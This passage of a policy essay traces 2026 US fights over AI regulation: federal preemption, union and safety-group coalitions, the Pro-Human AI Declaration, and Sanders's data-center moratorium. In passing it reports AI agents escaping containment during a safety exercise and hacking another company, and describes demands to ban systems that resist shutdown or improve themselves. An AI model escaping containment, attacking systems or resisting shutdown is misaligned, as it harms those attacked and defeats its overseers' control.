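Unions responded within days. The AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, said the federation would applaud a serious effort to regulate dangerous AI but opposed preempting the states' authority over "the development and implementation of AI", MeriTalk reported. AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act* quotes a blunter response, "Hard no", from Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union and Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union, and describes the bill as a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense. Their statement does not mention the draft's worker title or its safety audits.

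On June 18 more than 100 organizations sent congressional leaders a letter from Demand Progress, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). The signers included SEIU, the communications workers, the Writers Guild of America West, groups representing voice actors and songwriters, and the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group. They accepted that the draft's transparency rules and workforce training were worthwhile, but said Congress could pass these at any time and "should not have to buy them" with preemption. They also warned that the draft would not require any company to make its product safe or keep a dangerous one off the market.

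The letter listed the ELVIS Act among the laws at stake. The act's ban on releasing an imitation of a singer's voice looks like a rule about using AI, so it might well have survived under Trahan's distinction. The signers argued that companies would sue anyway, and that a state attorney general with a small budget might give up before a court decided.

The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission, Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, rejected the draft the day it appeared, saying that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". In the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), they wrote that they had worked with labor, civil society, industry and academics for months, and that many of those groups did not think the document could be a basis for productive dialogue. The Congressional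 Labor Caucus (2026) had written to the commission in March about the framework the commission was developing. Lieu later faulted Trahan and Obernolte for not building consensus first, according to Legis1. Bullock thought the commission's criticism was misguided because no other bill in Congress came closer to meeting the moment.

The safety groups supported some parts of the draft and objected to others. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, and favored the audits. But he said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Carson called restricting the states a "generational mistake".

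The bill also faced opposition from industry and conservatives. NetChoice, a technology trade group, complained of an "aggressive auditing regime" that could expose trade secrets, and Texas Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Both would probably have objected whatever the safety groups did.

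### The advertisements against Trahan

Americans for Responsible Innovation started advertising in Trahan's district on June 1, three days before the draft came out. It had run a petition against her since May with Encode, Public Citizen, Demand Progress and local chapters of Indivisible, a progressive network. Both efforts began before the audit clauses were published, though Trahan had already announced that she was working on a preemption bill. In MacKenzie's announcement, *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*, Carson argued that Trahan could pass federal safeguards without "sweeping away kids' safety, civil rights, and privacy protections".

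The columnist Keller described the two ads, part of a six-figure purchase. One showed footage of 1960s civil rights marches, then a headline about AI discriminating at work, and said that AI oligarchs wanted to roll back civil rights and that Trahan was taking their side. The other played "Amazing Grace" over headlines about chatbots linked to a suicide and a school shooting. Keller thought the ads ludicrous and contrasted them with Carson's Boston Globe op-ed, in which Carson conceded that Trahan was right to seek federal standards and that the draft would preserve many state rules. Trahan replied that she was making the toughest state laws national and letting states help enforce them.

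Neither ad mentions catastrophic risk, according to Keller's description. Their only economic framing was in the headline about discrimination at work, and the rest came from civil rights and child safety. A group mainly concerned with frontier models was using its allies' arguments to attack the sponsor of the strongest federal frontier-model rules on offer.

The campaign had support from state legislators and local groups. The Office of State Sen. Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) announced a letter from legislators in 42 states, written with Americans for Responsible Innovation. The letter cited harms to "children, workers, artists and creators, families, and consumers". Massachusetts civic groups and Indivisible chapters sent Trahan their own letter, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal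 AI regulation plan* (2026).

The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which opposed the draft, published a poll in which 63 percent of her constituents objected to her efforts to weaken laws on catastrophic risk and 71 percent objected to her efforts to weaken chatbot laws. These descriptions presuppose that she was weakening the laws, which she disputed, so the poll shows little about what voters thought of the actual trade.

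### Leicht's charge

Leicht, the policy commentator who expects a broad movement to lose sight of existential risk, had proposed such a trade in the autumn of 2025. *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* suggested that safety groups accept fairly broad preemption in return for narrow but strong federal rules on frontier models, with something like hands-off testing before release as the minimum. Unions and child-safety groups had united easily against the moratorium because it threatened the laws each of them favored. Leicht argued that they would have no such reason to fight for a safety clause when they could have a bill about jobs or children without one. He doubted that they would risk their own bill to save the clause if industry wanted it cut in the last days of a negotiation.

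Leicht returned to the subject in July 2026 in *The Flood*, an essay mostly about how wealthy AI employees should spend their political money. He argued that the safety groups had made two bets, believing that time was on their side and committing themselves to the alliance that beat the moratorium. He thought most of that alliance, from unions to populists, would never give up state laws for narrow safety gains. The safety groups therefore could not do so without breaking with their partners, and their champions risked acting like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat".

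He admitted to liking the draft but thought it would probably have failed even without the alliance. He worried about the next politician who cares about frontier safety but disagrees with labor about economics or with musicians about copyright. After seeing what happened to Trahan, that person might decide to stay out of AI policy.

### The case for holding out

The coalition had a serious answer. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were already law, Illinois lawmakers had just passed audit requirements, and states were finding it much easier than Congress to legislate. AI can change a lot in three years, so giving up the states' power to respond until 2029 would have been a significant loss even for a campaigner who cared only about preventing catastrophes. Bullock's main objection was also that states would lose this power.

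Waiting had paid off so far, too:

| Proposal | State laws blocked | Offered on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, June 2025 | Nearly all AI laws, for ten years | Nothing |
| Blackburn–Cruz deal, June 2025 | Nearly all for five years, with exemptions for child safety and likeness | Nothing |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | Broad preemption | No meaningful federal standard |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically on model development, for three years | Audits, published safety frameworks, incident reports, more money for CAISI |

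Trahan's own later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would leave stronger state laws in place. But none of these offers has become law, and better terms help only if they are eventually accepted. Leicht had warned in November 2025 that delay stops the industry from getting what it wants but does much less to get safety laws passed. Meanwhile, the executive branch is acting without Congress. Eight days after the draft appeared, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model. Bullock cited this as proof that waiting leaves safety decisions to improvised orders with no due process for the companies.

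The coalition's last argument is about votes. As Leicht fairly summarizes it in *The Flood*, Democrats will write technology regulation, and no Democrat can win an election or build a majority against labor, child-safety groups and public opinion. The week after the draft came out, AI dominated much of the AFL-CIO's national convention, where Shuler told reporters that politicians were either "with workers" or "with millionaires", according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Leicht replies that a law also needs 60 votes in the Senate, so somebody must be able to argue for AI safety to Republicans and to Democrats who like the technology industry.

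### A price paid in bargaining

The worker provisions in the Great American AI Act did not displace any safety provisions. The draft put audits and layoff notices in separate titles, and nobody proposed trading one for the other. The alliance also cannot explain all of the safety groups' opposition, since Bullock reached a similar conclusion on legal grounds alone.

The two sides disagree about a narrower bill. Bullock suggested replacing only the state catastrophic-risk laws with the stronger federal version and leaving everything else to the states. He thought an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would then support the bill or stay neutral, as would many child-safety advocates. Steinhauser's condition that a standard protect as much as it preempts would allow the same bargain.

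In Shuler's statement, the AFL-CIO opposes taking away any of the states' authority over AI development, whatever Congress offers in return. Americans for Responsible Innovation had accepted much the same principle that spring, when it signed a joint letter with the AFL-CIO saying that federal law should be "a floor, not a ceiling". The Economic Policy Institute published the letter. Carson used the same image against Trahan's draft. Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, complained that preemption had become a "litmus test" that made it hard even to agree on what deal was on offer.

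To accept Bullock's bargain, then, Carson's group would have to go back on a letter it signed with the country's largest labor federation and campaign for a bill the unions oppose. It might still do so for strong enough audits. But an ally that helps a safety group defeat a bad bill also gains some say over which good bills the group can accept.

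## What unions and safety groups sign together

Opposing preemption let unions and safety groups work together without agreeing on what an AI law should contain. In March 2026, three labor organizations also joined a declaration whose demands included a ban on superintelligence, and that spring safety groups signed a letter about protecting workers. In September, 20 organizations, none of them unions, asked the Senate for binding rules on the most advanced AI.

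### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The declaration came out of a meeting at a New Orleans hotel in early January. About 90 people attended, including progressive organizers, religious leaders, union representatives and MAGA commentators. They did not know who else was coming until they arrived, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the meeting, excluded technology companies. Their executives had attended a 2017 conference on beneficial AI, and Emilia Javorsky, an institute program director, said corporate influence had dominated earlier discussions. Attack of the Fanboy reported in a separate article that the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) helped draft the declaration.

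The institute released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on March 4. Its 33 principles fall under five headings, which range from keeping humans in charge to holding AI companies accountable. Under the declaration, nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it, which is almost exactly what the institute's 2025 statement asked for. The declaration also calls for off-switches on powerful systems and a ban on building systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement or resist being shut down. Other principles would make developers legally liable for the harm their products do. The institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), highlighted one on criminal liability for executives responsible for certain egregious harms.

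The declaration is much vaguer about work. Its introduction describes a race to replace people, first as creators and caregivers and later in most jobs. The principles call only for society to share AI's economic benefits broadly and for major decisions about how AI changes work to have democratic support. They don't include layoff notice, bargaining rights, limits on workplace surveillance or a retraining fund.

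The organizers connected the two subjects by treating superintelligence as a threat to employment. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, said that a few companies openly want to build superintelligence, "which, by definition, can replace every human job", according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. Anthony Aguirre, its chief executive, said in the press release that AI companies were about to wreak havoc on the economy by eliminating jobs. This economic argument for a catastrophic-risk provision is more direct than any that campaigners used for SB 1047. If superintelligence would take every job, a union can support banning it for the same reason it opposes layoffs. The argument doesn't help warehouse workers whose shifts are already set by software that is far from superintelligent.

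The declaration's website shows the logos of 42 organizations. Three are labor bodies: the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the AFT and SAG-AFTRA. Some news reports also named the Writers Guild, but it is not on the declaration's list. The safety groups include ControlAI and PauseAI, which want the strictest limits on AI development, and the Alliance for Secure AI. Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, signed as individuals.

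These signatures were a real step for labor. Until then, SB 1047 was the only bill on frontier developers that SAG-AFTRA had endorsed, and the AFL-CIO's technology institute had no comparable public position on superintelligence. But the AFL-CIO itself is not among the signers, and because the declaration is a set of principles, signing it required no further action or spending from unions, and no legislator had to vote on it.

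### Two letters to Congress

The Economic Policy Institute led the workers' letter of spring 2026 jointly with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the groups We Build Progress and Workshop. Forty organizations had signed when it was delivered. The Future of Life Institute and Oxfam America added their names by May 7, and the Economic Policy Institute published the final version as *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). Nine of the 42 signers are labor organizations, namely the AFL-CIO, its technology institute and seven unions. Most of the others work on civil rights, employment law, women's rights or economic policy.

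The signers made general demands. They praised members of Congress who had introduced bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and labor-market data, and urged the House Democrats' AI commission to rely on colleagues who understand labor protections. They wanted a federal minimum that focused on workers' rights and livelihoods and left states free to do more. They did not specify what a company would have to do before replacing staff with software.

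The letter doesn't mention biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure or loss of control. It comes closest with a poll in which 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans favored keeping existing rules for AI security, which the signers cited as support for "AI safety measures". A member of Congress could agree with the whole letter and still oppose testing frontier models.

In the September letter, by contrast, the signers wrote that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They cited whistleblower accounts and a summer of incidents involving groups of AI agents. The letter, dated September 16, was addressed to Senate leaders John Thune and Chuck Schumer and to all senators, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published it on its website.

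The signers asked for mandatory safety standards for advanced AI, set by the government rather than the companies. They also asked for mandatory independent evaluation of models and their development, including models that a company uses only internally, and for federal law to let states add their own rules. They called these the least they would expect of a federal framework, and said whistleblower protection and rules on children's chatbots also deserved attention. They did not mention jobs, pay or working conditions.

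| | Declaration, March | Workers' letter, spring | Senate letter, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 42 shown on its website | 42, two of them added after delivery | 20, and five individuals |
| Labor organizations | 3 | 9 | None |
| Most advanced AI | Ban superintelligence for now; require off-switches | Nothing | Binding standards set by government |
| Outside checks | Independent oversight of highly autonomous systems | Nothing | Mandatory independent audits |
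| Work | Broadly shared benefits; democratic say over major changes | Worker protections at the center of federal law | Nothing |
| State laws | No principle on preemption | States may go further | States may go further |

None of the three texts asks for a halt to building data centers, a subject that divides the unions.

Four organizations signed both letters: Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the consumer group Public Citizen. Only the Future of Life Institute and Public Citizen also signed the declaration. In California, by contrast, unions had backed SB 53, but no safety group was on the supporter lists for the unions' workplace bills.

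### Why no union signed in September

There are a few good explanations, other than indifference, for why unions can seem to care about catastrophic risk only when someone ties it to jobs.

Americans for Responsible Innovation may not have asked the unions, as there is no public record of its invitations. But it looked beyond AI specialists, because 12 of the 20 organizations work mainly on other subjects, among them Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Another was Demand Progress Action, whose sister organization had published the June letter, signed by several unions, against the Great American AI Act, so contacts with unions were available.

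On September 15, the day before the date on the letter, the Future of Life Institute held an all-day event in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. The speakers included Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, Randi Weingarten of the AFT and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA, according to *The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (2026), a hostile account from the World Socialist Web Site, a Trotskyist publication. The institute could presumably have asked these union leaders to sign the letter.

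Speed is a better explanation. A union often needs approval from its officers or board before it endorses legislation, and the letter may have come together in days. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had issued some of their starkest public warnings only the week before, and the two companies' chief executives then called for slower development. Even the Future of Life Institute, a small organization with no members to consult, added its name to the workers' letter only after Congress had received it.

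Senators were also still writing the framework when the signers urged them to include certain protections in "forthcoming" legislation. The California unions that supported SB 53 had been able to read its text. An AFL-CIO lobbyist might reasonably have preferred to wait for the Senate's text, especially since it might preempt state laws.

The letter's content is the least likely obstacle. Its signers took the same position on preemption that the AFL-CIO already held. Six months earlier, three labor organizations had endorsed a ban on superintelligence, which goes much further than an audit.

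The letter could still have put unions off because its signers called their three demands the minimum they would expect. Senators could have met all three in a bill that did nothing for workers. A federation that had spent the spring asking Congress to center workers would have had a reason not to help define an acceptable bill in those terms. This is a guess about motive, but it fits what unions did sign that year. They signed against preemption, for worker protections and for broad principles, but they did not sign a specific request to Congress for rules on frontier developers.

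The record is similar for the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which launched at the assembly. It describes itself as more than 50 groups from technology, philanthropy, advocacy, policy and research. Its member list includes Americans for Responsible Innovation but not the AFL-CIO or the AFT. Labor leaders spoke at the assembly but did not join the coalition, which is supposed to coordinate policy afterward. That may only reflect the coalition's design, since labor is not among the sectors it says it represents.

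Speaking there also had a political downside that signing the letter would not have had. Weingarten and Shuler shared a program with Bannon, Senator Marsha Blackburn and Amy Kremer, an organizer of the rally that preceded the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. The World Socialist Web Site accused the unions of giving the far right political legitimacy. Few union members read the site, but unions spend heavily to defeat politicians like Blackburn. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) treated the pairing as a sign that AI was upending political alliances.

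National Nurses United joined an action that was explicitly about extinction. It is the only labor union among the 18 partners listed on the page for Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a protest planned for October 20. The page puts quotations from AI researchers about human extinction above a pledge not to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives". PauseAI US uses a similarly broad message. The partner listing doesn't show how many nurses walked out, or whether the union has lobbied for a freeze.

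### The teachers' union and the companies that fund its academy

The AFT is the strongest example of a union that cares about more than work. Its president has moved further toward the safety movement than any other leader of a large American union in these cases. The union has about 1.8 million members, including teachers, nurses and public employees, and it takes money from three of the companies she wants to restrain.

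Weingarten had spoken about AI in broad terms for years. After a Senate forum in 2023, she said the technology raised serious concerns "for democracy and humankind", according to the American Federation of Teachers' *AFT's Weingarten Calls for AI Guardrails, Smart Regulation*. In July 2025 the union opened the National Academy for AI Instruction, which aims to train 400,000 educators. Microsoft is providing $12.5 million of the academy's five-year, $23 million budget, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten's AI "safety standard" is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026).

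Weingarten defended the academy by arguing that teachers should shape the technology before others did it for them. She said the union had approached the companies. "We're choosing the GPS system, not the driverless car," she told Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions. But in September 2025 two chapter leaders from the union's New York City local complained that the academy had opened with little input from the rank and file. One of them handed Weingarten their letter, *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten* (DeAngelis, 2025), along with a copy of Karen Hao's critical book about OpenAI.

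Weingarten's position on AI became more restrictive the following year. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) quotes her in April 2026 wanting Congress to ensure "that the human being is in charge of society". A month later she called for limits on screens and on students' use of AI. Sparks (2026) of Education Week noted that less than a year earlier the union had wanted a "seat at the table" with the companies. Weingarten's ten-point plan included a safety and privacy standard for AI in schools and a tax on large technology companies. She said Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in principle to its main tenets. Chalkbeat's *Randi Weingarten backs crackdown on classroom technology* (2026) reports that her spokesman then clarified that the union had not asked them about the tax.

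In early September the union and Microsoft announced the school standard. American Federation of Teachers' *AFT, UFT and Microsoft Announce ‘National AI Safety & Privacy Standard’* (2026) describes months of intense negotiations before the announcement. The union describes the standard's protections as legally enforceable. The World Socialist Web Site reads the agreement as barring Microsoft from training AI models on students' and teachers' data, but excluding general-purpose products such as Microsoft 365 and Copilot, which schools use every day. School districts get the protections only if they ask, and the agreement expires after two years. The publication is hostile to Weingarten, and its reading may be ungenerous. But exclusions like these are easy to check against a contract and would matter a great deal to a parent.

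In that agreement, "safety" means privacy and the treatment of children. Microsoft could keep every promise in it while training a model that could help someone build a weapon. A week later, on September 15, the day of the assembly, the AFT told the Treasury secretary that debt-financed spending on AI posed an "existential threat" to its members' retirement security (American Federation of Teachers, *AFT Demands Financial Regulators Investigate AI Bubble Risks to Workers' Retirement Security*, 2026). "Existential" is also a favorite word of the safety movement, but the union meant that pension funds could lose money if the boom ended badly.

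Five days later, Weingarten did write about extinction. Her column, American Federation of Teachers' *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), asked officials to make safety as important as innovation. VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* quoted her as writing that warnings of rogue AI agents that "could dominate and even extinguish humanity" were no longer science fiction. The entertainers' letter for SB 1047 had also compared AI risks to science fiction, but it was referring to weapons and infrastructure.

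On December 1, Weingarten (2026) added to the warning in *We Must Keep Humans in Control* by calling for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier systems "that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks" until there were enforceable, independently verified safeguards. She also wanted to prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities, perhaps faster than people can follow.

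That is fully a catastrophic-risk provision, and it is stricter than the one the September letter proposed. The letter's signers wanted standards and audits for companies that would keep building, while Weingarten wants the most dangerous work to stop first. Her reasons were mostly those of the safety movement. She cited warnings from scientists and from people inside the companies, and she argued that competition among companies or nations did not excuse governments from acting. She also wrote in the essay that the race disregards workers' economic security, and she gave the danger to pensions its own paragraph, but she did not base her case for a pause on either.

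The AFT's name is missing from the September letter, but its president published the extinction warning four days later, so haste or the lack of an invitation explains the absence better than disagreement does. This can't be assumed for the other unions, whose leaders did not do the same.

### Whether the money matters

So far, the companies' money does not appear to have quieted the union. Weingarten took it in 2025 and became more critical in nearly every statement afterward. The sum is also small for an organization of this size, since $23 million over five years comes to about $2.50 a year for each member.

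The partnership could influence her in subtler ways. In December she added that a pause did not mean cutting ties with companies prepared to accept "real, binding safeguards", and gave the school standard as an example. A company could cite a classroom privacy agreement as proof that it accepts binding rules, and so use the union's endorsement in arguments about frontier models, which the agreement doesn't cover. There is no evidence that Microsoft has done this.

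Weingarten's position was also less awkward for her funders than it would have been a year earlier, because AI companies' own leaders had by then given similar warnings about rogue AI. On September 12 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and two days later OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of losing control of the future to AI. Irreplaceable's page for the walkout quotes both statements. Weingarten's warning about extinction followed within a week, and she went further than the two executives by asking for a compulsory pause.

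The timing makes it hard to credit the alliance alone for Weingarten's conversion. The AFT had been working with the Future of Life Institute since at least January, and she spoke at its assembly five days before the column appeared. But the researchers' warnings came out in the same weeks and were widely reported. Contact with the institute probably made her more receptive and gave her a vocabulary, but it is impossible to say whether she would have asked for a pause without it.

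A union president's public demand is better evidence for the broader-coalition hypothesis than the names on the declaration, because Weingarten committed herself in her own words to a specific prohibition on a subject that few of her members deal with at work. It still falls short of a union lobbying for a bill, since she made the demand in a first-person essay on her personal newsletter and did not name any legislation. In June she had rejected the Great American AI Act and its preemption of state laws, although the draft's audits came close to the independent verification she now wants.

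## The data-center moratorium and the split among unions

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, proposed a national moratorium on building data centers. His bill combines job loss, the power of billionaires and human extinction in one argument, more closely than any other bill in these cases. Randi Weingarten later said that the teachers' union did not support a national moratorium, Mills Rodrigo reported, months before she called for a pause on the most dangerous AI systems. The bill exposed a division within organized labor, because many construction workers now earn their living from data centers.

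### One argument for three fears

In February 2026 Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. That same month Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna filled a Stanford auditorium with more than 1,000 people for a town hall. Sanders condemned the use of AI to make billionaires richer and asked for worker protections, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sanders, Khanna denounce role of AI in wealth inequality* (2026).

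He combined the two subjects on March 25, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the moratorium. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), warns of a global race to "eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs" or to "build an AI that destroys the planet". Ocasio-Cortez talked mostly about harms people could already see, such as surveillance by immigration agents, sexual deepfakes and higher electric bills.

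Sanders blames the same people for all these worries. In his account, a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" are deciding the future of the economy, of democracy and of humanity, and a pause would let the public decide instead. This argument works well for jobs, where much depends on who owns the machines and who gets the profits. It works less well for extinction, because a company that shared its profits generously could still lose control of a superintelligence, and so could a government laboratory.

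The U.S. Senate text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* argues for a moratorium mostly in the industry's own words. Its findings begin with ten warnings or examples, six of which concern work. For instance, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman expects AI to automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, and Amazon reportedly plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. Only one of the ten, from Geoffrey Hinton, estimates the chance of extinction, at 10 to 20 percent. The text also gives the net worth of five of the men it mentions, starting with Elon Musk's $826.6 billion.

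Other findings in Sanders's bill quote people who have called for regulation or a slowdown, and include the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter and its 2025 statement against superintelligence. Sanders thus put the safety movement's demands into a bill whose evidence is mainly about jobs.

### What the bill would do

The bill would stop anyone from building or upgrading an "artificial intelligence data center". That covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either very power-hungry server racks or liquid cooling, which are typical of AI hardware. Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws that met three conditions and expressly ended the moratorium:

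- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to make sure they do not threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the economic gains, through policies that prevent AI from displacing them and that spread the companies' wealth among Americans.
- New data centers do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, get no government subsidies, need the approval of nearby communities, and create union jobs.

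The federal approval condition is a catastrophic-risk provision, stricter than SB 1047, which would have had developers judge their own models. But the bill would not set up the review, and until Congress did, companies could keep using their existing data centers to train and release models. Because approval would come before release, it might also miss a model that a company used only internally.

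In principle, the structure protects against one demand crowding out the other. Negotiators could not drop safety review in exchange for help for workers, because Congress would have to deliver both before anyone could build data centers. But each condition brings its own opponents, and the one on displacement may be impossible to meet, because no law can ensure that a technology this general displaces no workers.

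Sanders also tried to address foreign competition. The bill's findings quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as willing to slow down if others did. The bill would therefore ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. That would put pressure on countries that depend on American hardware, but China could keep building with chips it makes itself. In late March, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called the moratorium "idiocy" that would only let China move faster.

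On the day of the announcement, Daly wrote in the Associated Press article *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026), and neither version has become law. Local campaigns did much better. By Sanders's count in March, more than 100 communities had already enacted moratoriums, and 12 states were considering one.

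In September Sanders took a more direct approach, announcing a bill with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, that would immediately pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. His announcement cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He still blamed the oligarchs, but he did not mention jobs in the remarks Axios quoted.

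### The unions on Sanders's stage

On April 16, Sanders held a press conference with top labor leaders, including Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers, Weingarten, and Becky Pringle of the National Education Association (NEA), the largest teachers' union. Axios reported that he was gathering them to press Congress for the data-center moratorium.

The union leaders talked about work. Shapero reports in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* that Shuler called AI "a worker's issue" and the race to advance it "reckless and dangerous". Fain compared the promises about AI to those made for NAFTA, the 1994 trade agreement with Canada and Mexico that many people blame for factory job losses. Pringle said robots could not replace teachers. Sanders asked how anyone could "throw millions of people out on the street" without a plan.

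Wilkins's *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs* presented the event as a united front that renewed Sanders's call for a pause. But in the remarks it quoted, no union leader asked for a halt to data-center construction or mentioned extinction. Sanders's allies appeared on stage with him, and his bill included a worker provision, but they did not publicly ask for the bill.

Sanders discussed extinction with a different audience, a panel of American and Chinese computer scientists. None of the four panelists thought Hinton's estimate was overstated, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute put the risk of civilizational collapse from unregulated AI well above 20 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. Sanders complained that the Senate had not seriously discussed the danger. His bill connects the two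 arguments more closely than his events did.

### Why the building trades want the work

Construction unions have had good reason to keep building data centers. Private nonresidential construction spending excluding data centers was nearly 8 percent lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, according to Mills Rodrigo. Data-center spending reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction. It totaled more than $133 billion over two years.

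Electricians and pipefitters are often well paid by the hour but go from project to project, so a long construction boom matters more to them than to someone with a permanent job. In Northern Virginia, which has one of the densest clusters of data centers, members of Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) are working far more hours, and the local has taken on hundreds of new apprentices.

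The unions have also made formal agreements with the industry. On March 11, two weeks before Sanders announced his bill, NABTU (North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions) announced a partnership with OpenAI to train construction workers. In April it announced a labor agreement for the Michigan campus of Stargate, the data-center project of OpenAI and Oracle. Mills Rodrigo reported that unions with members on these sites had been leading opponents of moratoriums at the state and national levels.

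The building trades do want some rules. In January, NABTU (2026) thanked Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, for a bill that "promotes responsible data center development" by protecting the workers who build the sites. Sanders's bill would go further by requiring every new AI data center after the moratorium to pay prevailing wages and use registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements, which are contracts that set pay and conditions for a whole construction project before it starts. But NABTU was already negotiating such terms with the companies. Sanders was asking its members to give up current work in exchange for a legal guarantee of better terms on future projects that might never be built.

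The disagreement became public that summer. In August, Don Slaiman, political coordinator of IBEW Local 26, argued in the *New York Times* that the public should support data centers if it wanted to keep using Instagram, banking online and hailing an Uber. In September, Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union (OPEIU), replied in the *Guardian* that labor must unite against building data centers because of the technology they make possible.

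Slaiman and Turner were arguing about different things. Slaiman defended building data centers and the services people already use. Chatbots were only the last item on his list, and a data center that just streamed films might fall outside Sanders's definition. Turner was concerned with how companies will use the new computing power, including its effects on office workers like those he represents. Both can be right, because a data center can keep an electrician employed for a year and then run software that does a bookkeeper's job.

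Turner's remedy also depends on everyone joining in. If one local refused to wire a data center, the developer would probably hire another contractor, perhaps a nonunion one, and the technology would arrive anyway. Local 26 would lose the wages without helping the bookkeepers. Avoiding this would require a common position, and the AFL-CIO would have to overrule some of its strongest members to adopt one. Mills Rodrigo thinks this is why its leaders have been reluctant to side with the roughly seven in ten Americans who oppose an AI data center in their area. He adds that workers' savings increasingly depend on the share prices of AI companies.

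| Union or federation | Whom it represents | Position on building data centers |
|---|---|---|
| NABTU | 14 construction unions | Partnership with OpenAI; labor agreement for Stargate in Michigan |
| IBEW Local 26 | Electricians around Washington, D.C. | Its political coordinator argued for them |
| Boilermakers and Laborers | Power-plant and construction workers | Backed the 2026 permitting law |
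| OPEIU | Office and professional workers | Its president wants labor united against them |
| Longshore workers and flight attendants | Dock, warehouse and hotel workers; airline crews | Opposed the 2026 permitting law |
| National Nurses United and NEA | Nurses; teachers | Opposed the 2026 permitting law |
| AFT | Teachers, nurses and public employees | Does not support a national moratorium |
| AFL-CIO | Federation that includes both sides | Critical of the AI race; backed the permitting law, according to the boilermakers |

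### The jobs argument for building faster

In late 2026, Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which makes data centers easier to build. Two Democrats, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, and two Republicans, Mike Lee of Utah and Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, introduced it on September 30. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1. President Trump signed it two days later, and the White House promised "more American jobs" in its announcement, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

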